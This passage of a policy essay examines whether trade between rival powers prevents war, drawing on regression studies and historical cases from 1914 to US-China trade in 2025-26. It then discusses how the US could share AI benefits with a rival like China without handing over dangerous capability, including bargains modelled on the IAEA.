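Here *b* is what a country imports from its rival and *m* is what it imports from everyone else, both as shares of income. War destroys a share *λ* of output, raises the cost of trading with the rival by *τ*<sub>b</sub>, and raises the cost of trading with others by *τ*<sub>m</sub>. The parameter *σ* measures how easily buyers can switch between different countries' goods. The chance that a dispute escalates is 1 − (loss/*V*)², where *V* measures how uncertain the two sides are about each other.

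A country loses more from war with a rival when it imports more from that rival, because war makes those imports more expensive. Importing more from third countries reduces the loss, because the country then relies less on the domestic and rival industries that the war would damage.

For example, suppose that war destroys 10 percent of output and makes trade with the rival 30 percent more expensive, but leaves other trade unaffected. Let *σ* be 8, close to economists' usual estimates, and *V* be 0.15:

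| Imports from the rival | Imports from everyone else | Loss from war | Chance that a dispute escalates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of income | 30% of income | 12.5% | 31% |
| 10% | 30% | 14.0% | 13% |
| 5% | 60% | 12.1% | 35% |
| 10% | 60% | 13.6% | 18% |

In this example, each dollar of trade with the rival affects the risk of war much more than a dollar of other trade. If all trade grows in proportion, the risk rises only if the rival supplies less than about 4.5% of the country's imports. Most pairs of countries are well below that level, so in the model, opening to trade with the whole world can make war more likely between most pairs.

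Martin and colleagues tested this on 223,788 dyad-years, using trade figures from four years earlier. Consistent with the theory, pairs of states that traded more with each other had fewer disputes, and pairs that traded more with the rest of the world had more. For countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart, the average chance of a dispute in 2000 was 4.46 percent. It would have been 4.81 percent if their trade with each other had been at its 1970 level, 3.41 percent if only their trade with everyone else had been, and 3.67 percent if both had. The growth in trade between 1970 and 2000 therefore raised the risk by about a fifth.

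The pattern held when they also used instruments, including the trade preferences that Europe gave developing countries from 1971, which increased those countries' trade for reasons largely unrelated to disputes among them. The finding about trade with everyone else stayed statistically significant in nearly all their checks, while the effect of trade between two states was often only just significant.

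This finding applies less directly to great powers that are far apart. Beyond 2,000 kilometres, both kinds of trade had extremely small effects. In the preferred equation, the danger from trade with third countries falls to zero at about 3,100 kilometres, while Washington and Beijing are about 11,000 kilometres apart. The finding is more relevant to disputes between neighbours, such as China and Taiwan or Russia and the states on its western border, which might draw in other great powers.

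Other studies have found evidence of the opposite. Oneal and Russett found in 1997 that a country's total trade encourages peace, as does its trade with a particular partner. Gartzke and Li found fewer disputes among more open countries. *The Kantian Peace* found that when the world as a whole was highly interdependent, even states that did not depend on trade had fewer disputes with each other. The results may differ partly because Martin and colleagues separate trade with the rival from trade with everyone else and let both effects vary with distance. Their result is a serious warning, but it has not been established as a general rule.

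Sharing the benefits of AI would probably create many suppliers. If a government can get similar AI services from American, Chinese, European and Indian companies, or download free models, it loses little by quarrelling with any one of those countries. This would make it more independent and probably help its economy, but it would weaken the tie between any two rivals. Spreading AI widely could therefore have the opposite effect on the risk of war from tying the United States and China together.

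Trade's effect on war also depends on how countries are grouped. Martin and colleagues point out that in a world of only two coalitions, more trade between them would always make war between them less likely, since neither would have anyone else to trade with. By the same reasoning, trade agreements within a region should reduce conflict there but may make conflict with other regions more likely. If the United States and China each shared AI only with their friends, each bloc would probably be more peaceful internally but have less to lose by fighting the other.

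Having many suppliers could have the opposite effect in the case of AI. The model assumes that goods from different countries can replace one another, but the machines and software that chip factories need often can't be replaced this way. Martin and colleagues accept that trade with third countries might make war less likely in such cases.

The scale of a conflict could also matter. The data cover mostly small disputes, which barely affected the two states' trade with others. In the example above, trade with third countries starts to discourage war once fighting raises the cost of that trade by more than 1.4 percent. A war between the United States and China would block shipping lanes and bring vast sanctions, which would surely raise the cost by more than that. However, a government that expected a limited clash might not consider those losses.

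Governments may also respond to weaker trade ties by signing trade agreements. In later work, Martin and Mayer found that countries that trade more with the rest of the world have more political incentive to sign such agreements with each other, because without one they have less to lose from a conflict. Recent wars make these agreements harder to negotiate, so rivals would presumably find it easier to reach a deal on AI before a crisis than after one.

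### Capital markets and development

Economies also depend on each other through investment, which may matter more than trade. Investors react quickly to the threat of war, whereas enemies often keep trading goods. Gartzke and colleagues tested this by repeating Oneal and Russett's work with added measures of financial and monetary ties. Those ties usually had a significant effect, while the standard trade measures and joint democracy had a marginal effect or none. Gartzke and colleagues also cite a 1986 study by Mark Gasiorowski, who found that short-term capital flows increase conflict. Long-term investment by each country in the other's AI companies may therefore do more to preserve peace than short-term investment.

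Gartzke and Dong-Joon Jo found that pairs of liberal states have fewer military disputes but more nonmilitary ones. This fits the theory that economic ties let governments show resolve without using force. If AI ties work the same way, success might mean frequent arguments over chips and market access but fewer naval confrontations.

Erik Gartzke's *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) found that open capital markets, economic development and similar foreign policy interests are associated with fewer military disputes, and that these factors account for the peace other scholars had credited to democracy. Gartzke expected development to give countries less reason to fight their neighbours, because rich countries gain less from seizing land. He also thought it might lead to more disputes with distant states, because rich countries can afford to send forces farther. His results supported both expectations.

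Allan Dafoe replied in 2011 that Gartzke's conclusion about democracy depended on questionable statistical choices, including the treatment of missing data. His criticism applies more to the claim that capitalism replaces democracy as an explanation for peace than to the link between financial ties and peace.

If Gartzke is right about distance, growth from AI could reduce disputes over borders while giving more countries the means to compete far from home. The United States and China do not share a border, and their most dangerous disagreements concern places much nearer to China than to the United States. Growth alone would make it easier for both to keep forces near those places.

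### Few great-power wars and no AI

Schneider and Barbieri (1999) noted in *Globalization and Peace* that much of the statistical work found a clear and direct peaceful effect of trade, while recent mathematical models mostly predicted a negligible effect on conflict and one important model predicted more conflict. Either the models miss something about trade, or the regressions reflect something else that peaceful trading partners have in common. More data on great powers would help settle which, but there isn't much to collect.

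Fewer than 100 wars between states have killed 1,000 or more soldiers since 1815. Martin and colleagues say this is too few for truly robust estimates of what causes war. When they counted only wars, trade with the rival and trade with everyone else still had opposite effects, but the estimates became less precise.

Great powers provide even less evidence. The three dyads formed by the United States, China and Russia (or the Soviet Union) provide 228 dyad-years between 1950 and 2025. If each pair had a 1 percent chance of war each year, the expected number of wars would be about 2.3. If trade cut that chance by 43 percent, the expected number would be about 1.3. There was one war, between the United States and China in Korea, which is consistent with either rate and with several others. All three countries had nuclear weapons for most of the period, so the effect of nuclear deterrence is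 hard to separate from the effect of trade.

AI has no such record. The studies measure mostly goods, and their main data end in 1992 or 2000, before cloud computing existed. A supplier of AI services can cut off a customer in seconds, while a steel buyer usually has some in stock. Trade figures record payments, so a free model that a whole economy relied on would count as no trade. Even the measure that Oneal and Russett prefer could show almost no dependence on foreign AI in a country whose hospitals and banks could not work without it.

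## Great powers that traded and great powers that fought

There are few great-power wars to analyze statistically, but historians know a good deal about each one, including what leaders thought they would lose by fighting. The table shows trade between seven pairs of powers as a share of national income. The figures are rough because they combine official trade statistics with estimates of income.

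| Pair | Year | Less dependent side | More dependent side | Direct war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Germany | 1913 | 4% (Germany) | 6% (Britain) | 1914 |
| Germany and Russia | 1913 | 4% (Germany) | 5% (Russia) | 1914 |
| United States and Japan | 1940 | 0.4% (United States) | 4% (Japan) | 1941 |
| France and West Germany | 1970 | 4% (West Germany) | 6% (France) | None |
| United States and Soviet Union | 1979 | 0.2% (United States) | 0.3% (Soviet Union) | None |
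| European Union and Russia | 2021 | 2% (EU) | 17% (Russia) | None, but Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 |
| United States and China | 2024 | 2% (United States) | 3% (China) | None since Korea |

Relative to income, France and West Germany traded about as much in 1970 as Britain and Germany did in 1913. The amount of trade therefore can't explain why Britain and Germany went to war in 1914, while a war between France and West Germany had become hard to imagine by 1970.

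### 1914

Britain was Germany's largest customer in 1913 and took about 14 percent of German exports. Germany was Britain's largest customer after India. Skeptics have cited these ties ever since as proof that trade does not prevent war.

In *Trading on Preconceptions* (2012), Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu argue that World War I began in a part of Europe with weak economic ties and reached the closely tied powers through their alliances. In the decades before 1914, the western powers generally settled their crises without bloodshed, as France and Germany did over Morocco, while crises in eastern Europe often turned violent. The war began with Austria-Hungary's attack on Serbia. Austria-Hungary's trade with Serbia was worth well under 1 percent of its income. From 1906 it had closed its border to Serbian livestock, and its share of Serbia's trade fell from more than 80 percent to about 30.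 Gartzke and Lupu add that the western powers, trying to make their alliances credible, let partners with little to lose make decisions for them.

Germany's trade with Russia fits this account badly. It was about as large as Germany's trade with Britain, and Germany supplied nearly half of Russia's imports. Yet Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August 1914, three days before Britain entered the war.

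German generals were afraid of Russia's growth. France was lending Russia up to 500 million francs a year for railways, some of which would carry troops towards the German border. The German foreign secretary later recalled that in spring 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff, told him that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years and that Germany should fight while it could still win. This is how a declining state reasons, which supports the realists. The French loans also show how sharing wealth with an ally can frighten a rival.

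Britain's decision exposes a gap in the argument from opportunity cost, because income from peace restrains a government only while it can still have peace. By the time the cabinet had to choose, the continent was already going to war and much of Britain's trade with it was lost either way. Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told Parliament that Britain would suffer "but little more" by fighting than by standing aside. Angell's bankers did press for neutrality, but they lost the argument within days. David Lloyd George, then in charge of the Treasury, later recalled the governor of the Bank of England begging him to keep Britain out.

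German planners also expected to keep some of their trade during the war. Moltke decided not to invade the Netherlands because he wanted a neutral "windpipe" for German imports. Martin and colleagues' model predicts this effect for trade with third countries.

### Japan and American oil

Japan imported about nine tenths of its oil in the late 1930s, roughly four fifths of it from the United States. It had been at war in China since 1937, so American oil was fuelling a war that Washington opposed. In July 1939 Washington gave notice that it would end the two countries' trade treaty, and in 1940 it restricted exports of aviation fuel and scrap metal.

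President Franklin Roosevelt let Japan keep buying ordinary oil because he expected it to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, if he cut off the supply. On 24 July 1941 he said the sales had been a way to keep war out of the South Pacific, and that "it has worked for two years". Japan was moving troops into southern Indochina at the time, and two days later Roosevelt froze Japanese assets. Britain and the Dutch followed. Japanese buyers then needed a licence for every purchase, and American officials never released the frozen money. Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt intended a complete embargo.

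Japan had about two years of oil in stock. Admiral Nagano Osami, the navy's chief of staff, complained in October that the navy was burning 400 tons an hour. Prime Minister Tojo Hideki told a conference before the emperor in November that Japan would become "a third-class nation" within two or three years if it did nothing. Neither man thought the odds were good, since the American economy was more than five times as large as Japan's, but they chose to attack because they expected worse odds later.

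Japan's case supports Copeland's view that dependence is dangerous once a state expects to lose its supply, but it doesn't show that oil sales caused the war. Japan's army wanted to keep its conquests in China, and the United States imposed the embargo in response. The sales postponed the clash, as Roosevelt had hoped, but didn't change Japan's aims.

Japan also depended on this trade far more than the United States did. Trade with Japan was worth about $385 million to the United States in 1940, or 0.4 percent of its income, so Washington could stop it at little cost. In November 1941 American officials drafted a three-month truce that would have restored some oil for civilian use if Japan withdrew from southern Indochina. Secretary of State Cordell Hull dropped it after China's government objected. An AI deal between two great powers could meet similar objections from allies who feared it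 would harm them.

### The Cold War

The United States and the Soviet Union hardly traded and never fought a declared war. In the early 1950s, American exports to the Soviet Union were worth less than $1 million in some years. From 1949, Washington and its allies ran a joint committee, CoCom, to keep advanced technology out of the Soviet bloc. But Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots over Korea, and several crises came close to war. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even.

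The usual explanation for this peace is nuclear deterrence, since both governments expected a war to destroy them. The case is consistent with commercial peace theory, whose supporters claim that trade makes war less likely, not that a lack of trade always leads to war.

In the 1970s Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger tried to give Moscow a stake in good relations through grain sales and credit. American forces still went on nuclear alert in October 1973, during the Arab–Israeli war. U.S.–Soviet trade reached about $4.5 billion in 1979, less than 0.2 percent of American income, and that December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. President Jimmy Carter cancelled the sale of 17 million tons of grain. Argentina and others sold Moscow much of what it needed, and Ronald Reagan ended the embargo in 1981. The two countries traded too little to test whether trade restrains a superpower, but the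 embargo shows that a supplier has little leverage when buyers have alternatives.

Soviet relations with China come closer to benefit sharing. In the 1950s Moscow supplied designs, machinery and specialists for 156 large industrial projects in China and gave early help towards a nuclear bomb. As the two governments quarrelled over ideology and leadership of the communist world, the Soviet Union withdrew its roughly 1,400 specialists in the summer of 1960, leaving many projects half built. Trade fell from about $2 billion in 1959 to under $60 million in 1969, the year Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border.

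Political disputes ended the economic relationship between China and the Soviet Union, so the fall in trade probably did not cause the fighting. Still, one of the largest technology transfers of the century did not keep the two countries friendly for even fifteen years. The transfer left China better able to compete with the Soviet Union, and the abrupt withdrawal of Soviet aid strengthened Mao Zedong's case for self-reliance. Both governments had nuclear weapons by 1969, which did not prevent that year's border clashes but may have helped contain them.

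### France and West Germany

France and Germany had fought three wars in seventy years when Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, proposed in May 1950 that they place their coal and steel production under a common authority. He said war between them would become "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". Four other countries joined them, and the European Coal and Steel Community began work in 1952. Its High Authority had nine members who took no instructions from governments. It could tax coal and steel producers, inspect firms and fine those that broke the rules.

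France acted partly out of concern for relative gains. The occupying powers had limited West German steel production to 11.1 million tons a year, more than France made, and Bonn wanted to raise the limit to 14 million. Jean Monnet, who drafted the Schuman Plan, expected the limits to disappear and France to lose its hold over German industry. Pooling coal and steel gave France lasting rights over that industry and West Germany equal treatment. West Germany, a rising state, accepted limits on its own power while others could still impose them, which is Fearon's remedy for the commitment problem.

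This is the strongest historical support for sharing between rivals, especially for Goldstein and Salib's idea of a joint laboratory. But other things also kept the peace. France and West Germany were both democracies that feared the Soviet Union and had American protection. Foreign troops occupied West Germany, which joined NATO in 1955 after promising not to make nuclear weapons on its territory. France could overlook West Germany's larger gains because the United States guaranteed French security, and no power could give Washington and Beijing such a guarantee.

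Trade between France and West Germany grew after their political settlement. West Germany bought about a tenth of France's exports in 1958 and about a fifth in 1970. Close trade may have made the peace more durable, but the two countries had already stopped planning for war against each other.

### Russia and Europe

West German governments started buying Soviet gas in the 1970s and later hoped trade would slowly change Russia, a policy Germans called *Wandel durch Handel*, or change through trade. In 2021 Russia supplied about 45 percent of the European Union's gas imports. The EU was Russia's largest trading partner, and oil and gas brought in about 45 percent of Russia's federal budget. The dependence was mutual but much greater on Russia's side.

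After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Germany still backed a second gas pipeline under the Baltic, Nord Stream 2. In February 2022 Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine. That April, President Frank-Walter Steinmeier, a former foreign minister, said that holding on to the pipeline had been a mistake. The Kremlin had also misjudged the costs. Russia had built up reserves of about $640 billion, and Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of them. Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, admitted that nobody on his side had foreseen the freeze.

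Russia then tried to coerce Europe by cutting gas deliveries through the summer of 2022. In August the European gas price passed €300 per megawatt-hour, up from about €20 before the crisis. European governments kept arming Ukraine anyway and found other gas suppliers. By 2023 Russia's share of their gas imports was about 15 percent.

Supporters of the commercial peace can point out that Russia and the EU did not fight each other, and that Russia's trade with Ukraine had collapsed before the war. Russia's share of Ukraine's exports fell from about a quarter in 2012 to about 5 percent in 2021. But NATO's nuclear weapons may explain the peace between Russia and the EU just as well. The war also counts heavily against the hope that prosperity shared with one group of countries will protect others. Moscow apparently thought, as Grey had in 1914, that it would lose little more by fighting, because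 Europe needed its gas and had kept buying after Crimea.

### Tariffs, chips and rare earths

The United States and China have been testing their mutual dependence since 2018, when President Trump imposed tariffs on Chinese goods and China retaliated with its own. The average American tariff on Chinese goods rose from about 3 percent to about 19 percent in two years. Trade still recovered, reaching a record of about $690 billion in 2022, but it fell to about $415 billion in 2025, or 1.4 percent of American income.

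In October 2022 Washington restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. China, which refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, responded by restricting their export. In April 2025 Trump raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 percent, and China raised its own to 125 percent. China also began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Within weeks Ford had to halt production at a Chicago plant for lack of magnets. In May both sides cut their tariffs steeply. Washington then restricted sales of chip-design software to China, and lifted the restriction in July after China agreed to let more rare earths through.

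The sequence repeated that autumn. On 9 October China extended its controls to foreign products containing even traces of its rare earths, and Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. On 30 October he met Xi Jinping in South Korea, and each side suspended its newest measures for a year.

Mutual dependence let the United States and China use trade as a weapon against each other, and it also persuaded both to stop. Neither could quickly find another supplier, which is why their threats worked within weeks, while the American grain embargo on the Soviet Union failed over fifteen months. Each government held back because it feared the other's next move, and each then tried to become less dependent. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer. China is building its own chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve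 humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on the "paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip it may buy with a licence. Bessent wants to "de-risk" the relationship without cutting it off. If both countries become less dependent, each will have less reason to hold back.

The truces have not lasted long enough to change what either government expects. They ran for 90 days, then another 90, then a year. Reuters' *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods* (2026) reported in September that the latest extension added two months. China extended its pause on rare-earth controls for the same period (Fitzgerald, 2026, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*). Both now run out on 10 January 2027. By Copeland's reasoning, a company or a general staff that must plan several years ahead would be unwise to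 count on supplies under such a truce.

Chinese companies had been getting around US chip controls by renting computing power from data centres abroad. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, requires licences for advanced chips in overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Washington has shown that it will cut off rented computing, so Chinese companies will presumably place less value on any future offer of access.

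China's military displays around Taiwan have grown despite trade, though trade may have kept them from becoming something worse. In August 2022, during the record year for trade, China fired eleven ballistic missiles into the waters around Taiwan after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island. Taiwan counted about 380 Chinese military aircraft in its air defence zone in 2020 and more than 3,000 in 2024.

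A war over Taiwan would begin in a well-connected part of the world economy, unlike the 1914 war, which Gartzke and Lupu say began in a weakly connected one. Taiwan sent about 42 percent of its exports to mainland China and Hong Kong in 2021 and about 32 percent in 2024, so this tie is loosening too.

### The Washington summit and the AI channel

According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), when Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to keep working on tariff cuts for about $30 billion of goods, mostly harmless ones such as farm products and holiday decorations. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, hold a dialogue on AI, and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said it was still trying to get rare-earth shipments back to "appropriate levels", which suggests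 that China was holding some back during the truce.

Even if each country cuts tariffs on $30 billion of the other's goods, the combined $60 billion would be only about a seventh of their 2025 trade. Governments usually begin with goods that neither side could use as a weapon, because concessions on them carry little risk. For the same reason, trade in those goods does little to restrain either side.

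Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) described the subject of the dialogue as AI's "risks and benefits", and the White House used the same words. Neither government has since published a commitment to share benefits, whether computing power, access to models or income. The channel is for sharing information about accidents, which could keep one side from mistaking a runaway system for an attack. That danger is real, but it is different from the fear of losing the AI race. Such a channel also doesn't depend on trade, since Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 while trading almost nothing.

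The channel still lacks rules. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed that the two sides use the next round to agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents they must report and how fast, and what happens if one of them fails to report.

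Officials planned that round for November. The first took place in September as part of the regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release.

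It is unclear whether the November round met as a separate event. Bessent did not mention one when he described the trip afterwards. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still wrote of it as scheduled for that month in a column for the Chinese business outlet Caixin. Abiri's main complaint was that an incident channel only helps after something has gone wrong, so he argued that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

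The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without human involvement. This goes further than the understanding Joe Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported only a general call by Xi to keep AI under human control, and neither side has described a way to check compliance. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported Trump saying that he and Xi agreed guardrails for AI were good, though in September he had been reluctant to add any because he feared losing America's lead.

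The meeting did little for trade. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described warm gestures and unresolved disputes over chips. Officials left the tariff cuts and the future of the truce to the December G20 summit in Miami. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the military understanding and that American laboratories had to stay ahead of "dangerous" Chinese models. For now, the two governments are cooperating on the risk of AI accidents while competing harder over who will have the technology.

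### What cases and regressions can each show

Famous cases are a biased sample, because people remember the crises that ended in war. In December 1895 President Grover Cleveland hinted at war with Britain over Venezuela's border. Britain was then buying nearly half of all American exports, and trade between the two countries was worth about 4 percent of American income, much like Anglo-German trade in 1913. Share prices in New York fell sharply, and the two governments went to arbitration. Few writers on trade and war mention this crisis, but a regression includes it on the same terms as 1914.

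A handful of great-power cases can refute a claim that trade makes war impossible, or that peace requires trade, but it can't settle whether trade lowers the odds of war. Suppose one great-power crisis in five ends in war, and that close trade cuts the risk by 43 percent, as Oneal and Russett estimated for ordinary disputes. Researchers would need nearly 280 crises with close trade and as many without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and great powers have had far fewer crises than that.

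Case studies show what leaders were weighing, which trade figures can miss. Grey thought Britain would lose its trade whatever he did. Trade statistics never recorded the Soviet specialists in China at their real value. A researcher using Oneal and Russett's measure would record American trade with Japan in 1940 as worth 0.4 percent of income, although Japan's cabinet believed that within two years its navy would be unable to fight without American oil.

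## Sharing benefits without sharing dangerous capability, and keeping the promise

The oil that American companies sold Japan before 1941 fuelled trucks and fishing boats as well as warships, and Washington could stop the sales whenever it chose. Sharing AI with a rival raises the same two problems. The leading country needs to give something useful without adding much to the rival's military strength, and the rival needs to believe that the supply will last. Solving one problem tends to make the other worse, because a benefit that the leader can withdraw at any moment is fairly safe to give but offers the rival little security.

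### Which benefits carry capability with them

The table ranks six things a leader might share, starting with the one that would add least to a rival's military or frontier AI capability. The ranking applies to a rival with skilled engineers but too few advanced chips, such as China.

| What the leader shares | What it adds to the rival's capability | Whether the leader can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
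| Money | Very little, if the rival can't buy better chips with it | Future payments only |
| Applications that do one job | Little, with some exceptions | Only if they run on the leader's servers |
| Monitored access to a general model | Some, within limits the leader sets | Yes, at once |
| Models that anyone can download | A lot, if they are better than the rival's own | No |
| Chips | A great deal | Only if the rival rents them |
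| Training methods | A great deal, and for every later model | No |

Sharing money adds little dangerous capability because Chinese laboratories lack chips that Washington won't let them buy at any price. A government that receives $10 billion for hospitals can still move $10 billion of its own to the army. But the United States and China already spend hundreds of billions a year on their armed forces, so a payment would have to be very large to matter.

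AI applications that do one job, such as reading chest X-rays for tuberculosis or forecasting floods, are usually hard to turn into weapons. But in 2022, researchers at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals changed a model that designed drugs while avoiding toxic molecules so that it favored toxic ones instead. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX.

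A general model can help with almost any desk work, including military desk work. If it runs on the leader's servers, the leader can monitor its use, refuse some requests, and slow or cut off access. Dennis and colleagues discuss this as "structured access". A rival can still gain some capability by training its own model on the answers, which developers call distillation.

People who download a model can remove its safeguards by training it further. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), governments need to update their export-control agreements to cover open models that someone could adapt to help spread nuclear weapons. A great power with good models of its own gains little from an open model unless the open model is better, but smaller states and criminal groups may gain much more.

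A buyer of 100,000 chips can use them to run hospital software, train a frontier model or simulate weapons, and the seller has little control over which. Dennis and colleagues think the provider has more control when customers rent chips instead. A cloud company can reduce or end a customer's access, and it can classify its customers' work to check that nobody is training a high-risk model. It can also give customers less freedom by renting out ready-made tools instead of direct use of the hardware.

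Training methods come last because they make every chip more productive. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by about two thirds each year. A laboratory that learned a year's worth of improvements could do with 100,000 chips what had previously taken 300,000, and no one could take that knowledge back. Chips and methods might swap places in the ranking if the rival had plenty of chips but few ideas.

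The ranking matters less when the recipient is a poor country. Dennis and colleagues point out that each of these resources is of little use without the others, so chips alone won't create a frontier laboratory in a country that is short of engineers, data and electricity. The larger risk is that the recipient passes them on.

AI safety research is harder to separate from capability than nuclear safety technology was. According to Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, the United States developed locks during the Cold War to stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation, and shared the technology with the Soviet Union. The locks made accidents less likely without making either arsenal more destructive. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) discusses what the government institutes that test AI models should tell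 their foreign counterparts. The methods testers use to draw out a model's dangerous abilities could help others misuse it. Research that makes AI safer also makes it more reliable, for military as well as civilian uses.

### Where benefits become power

Dennis and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal by Michel Justen on how the United States could trade AI benefits for cooperation. Justen distinguishes sharing benefits, which roughly preserves the balance of power between giver and recipient, from sharing power, which shifts it. To share benefits without sharing power, the United States could offer narrow tools, models one to three generations old, or computing power for running models but not for training them. Sharing power would mean handing over the most advanced models, offensive weapons, or a veto over which systems American laboratories build.

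Justen accepts that the line is blurry, since a very large payment that Washington could not take back would also shift the balance of power. One way to classify an offer is to ask what the recipient would still have if the two governments fell out. A country that used a model on American servers would have nothing, while one that held a copy of the model, the chips to run it and engineers who understood it would keep most of what it had gained.

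Shared benefits alone may not persuade a rival to accept much restraint. Justen thinks that if the United States wanted China to stop developing extremely advanced AI, China might fear that the United States would keep full control of the technology, break the agreement and leave China with little in return for stopping. Credible power sharing might secure agreements that benefits could not.

Generous offers carry their own risks. A state that expects payment for slowing down has a reason to speed up first so that it can ask for more. A large offer also signals that Washington considers AI decisive. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, a dramatic offer to pay for its restraint could help start such a race.

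### Trading restraint for technology

In *The IAEA Solution*, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager look for a bargain that neither side would have a reason to break. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects countries to check that they are not diverting it to weapons. The paper models two states competing over a technology. Research brings each state useful discoveries but may also cause accidents that harm both. At some unknown point, one discovery will give the state that makes it a lasting advantage.

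The laggard agrees to stop the line of research that leads to this breakthrough. In return, whenever the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard an older discovery that it has already tested. The leader stops sharing if it catches the laggard doing the forbidden research, and the laggard starts racing again if the leader stops sharing.

Both sides can benefit. The leader no longer risks losing the race or suffering from its rival's accidents. The laggard receives a growing stock of technology without paying for the research or repeating the leader's mistakes. The leader hands over one old discovery for each new one it makes, so the gap between them stays the same and the laggard remains as able to resume the race as when it signed. The leader's reason to keep its promise therefore doesn't weaken over time.

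Cash doesn't have this property. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 more to each state than losing it, and the laggard would have a 20 percent chance of winning. A race would cost the leader 20 on average, so it will pay up to 20 to prevent one. But the leader keeps moving ahead while the laggard stands still. If the laggard's chance falls to 10 percent after a few years and later to 2 percent, the most the leader will pay falls to 10 and then to 2. Once the laggard is too far behind to bother racing, the leader can stop paying.

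The laggard can foresee this, so it would do better to start racing just before the payments stop. Expecting that, the leader would stop paying slightly earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier payment, so the deal fails from the start. A single advance payment also fails, because the laggard can take the money and race. Regular payments might still work if progress were so slow that the leader would need the laggard's restraint for decades.

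### Why the gap can be too large or too small

Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards of winning are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. To see why, suppose the stake is still 100, the leader would lose advantages worth 10 by sharing, and the deal is worth 30 to the laggard. Suppose too that ordinary AI progress is so profitable that the laggard would keep researching without a deal, however far behind it was.

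| Laggard's chance of winning a race | What the leader does | What the laggard does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Offers to share, because a race would cost it 40 | Races, because racing is worth 40 and the deal 30 | Race |
| 20% | Shares, because a race would cost it 20 | Accepts, because racing is worth only 20 | Deal |
| 5% | Keeps its discoveries, because a race would cost it only 5 | Would accept a deal, but gets no offer | Race |

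In this example, a deal is possible only if the laggard's chance is between 10 and 30 percent. If the stake doubles to 200, the range falls to 5 to 15 percent. A bigger prize makes the leader willing to bargain with a weaker rival, but it makes a close rival harder to satisfy.

If ordinary AI progress were less profitable, a laggard that was far enough behind would give up without any deal. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) note in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that states learning they are far behind may leave the prize to their opponent, which lowers the risk of disaster. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing technology with such a state could bring it back into the race. They draw on Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), who find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a laggard that is far less capable, or only moderately hostile, uses a risky technology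 only if it catches up with the leader. A capable and very hostile laggard may cut corners before catching up.

The warning is compatible with the bargain because it concerns help that closes the gap, while the bargain keeps the gap constant. In the example, the laggard would abandon the deal if sharing raised its chance from 20 to 40 percent. To keep the gap constant, the leader would have to share older discoveries at about the rate it made new ones, and two governments that distrust each other would have to agree on how far apart they were. A mistake in either direction could do harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that a state that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and too little in safety.

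Stafford and Trager also show that the bargain can work even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly. A laggard that cheats risks losing a steady supply of technology, which may be worth more than a small chance of winning in secret.

A more serious limit of their bargain is that it protects the laggard only until the breakthrough. After that, the leader has its lasting advantage and the laggard's threat to resume racing is worthless. The model also leaves out war, so it can't rule out the early attack that Katzke and Futerman fear. The bargain fits a race for commercial and political advantage much better than a race in which the loser expects to be defenceless.

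### What the nuclear bargain achieved

President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace in 1953, offering other countries civilian nuclear technology under international supervision. The IAEA followed in 1957 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. In the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and all parties promised "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses. The IAEA Bulletin (2005) describes this as a system of rewards in return for giving up nuclear weapons.

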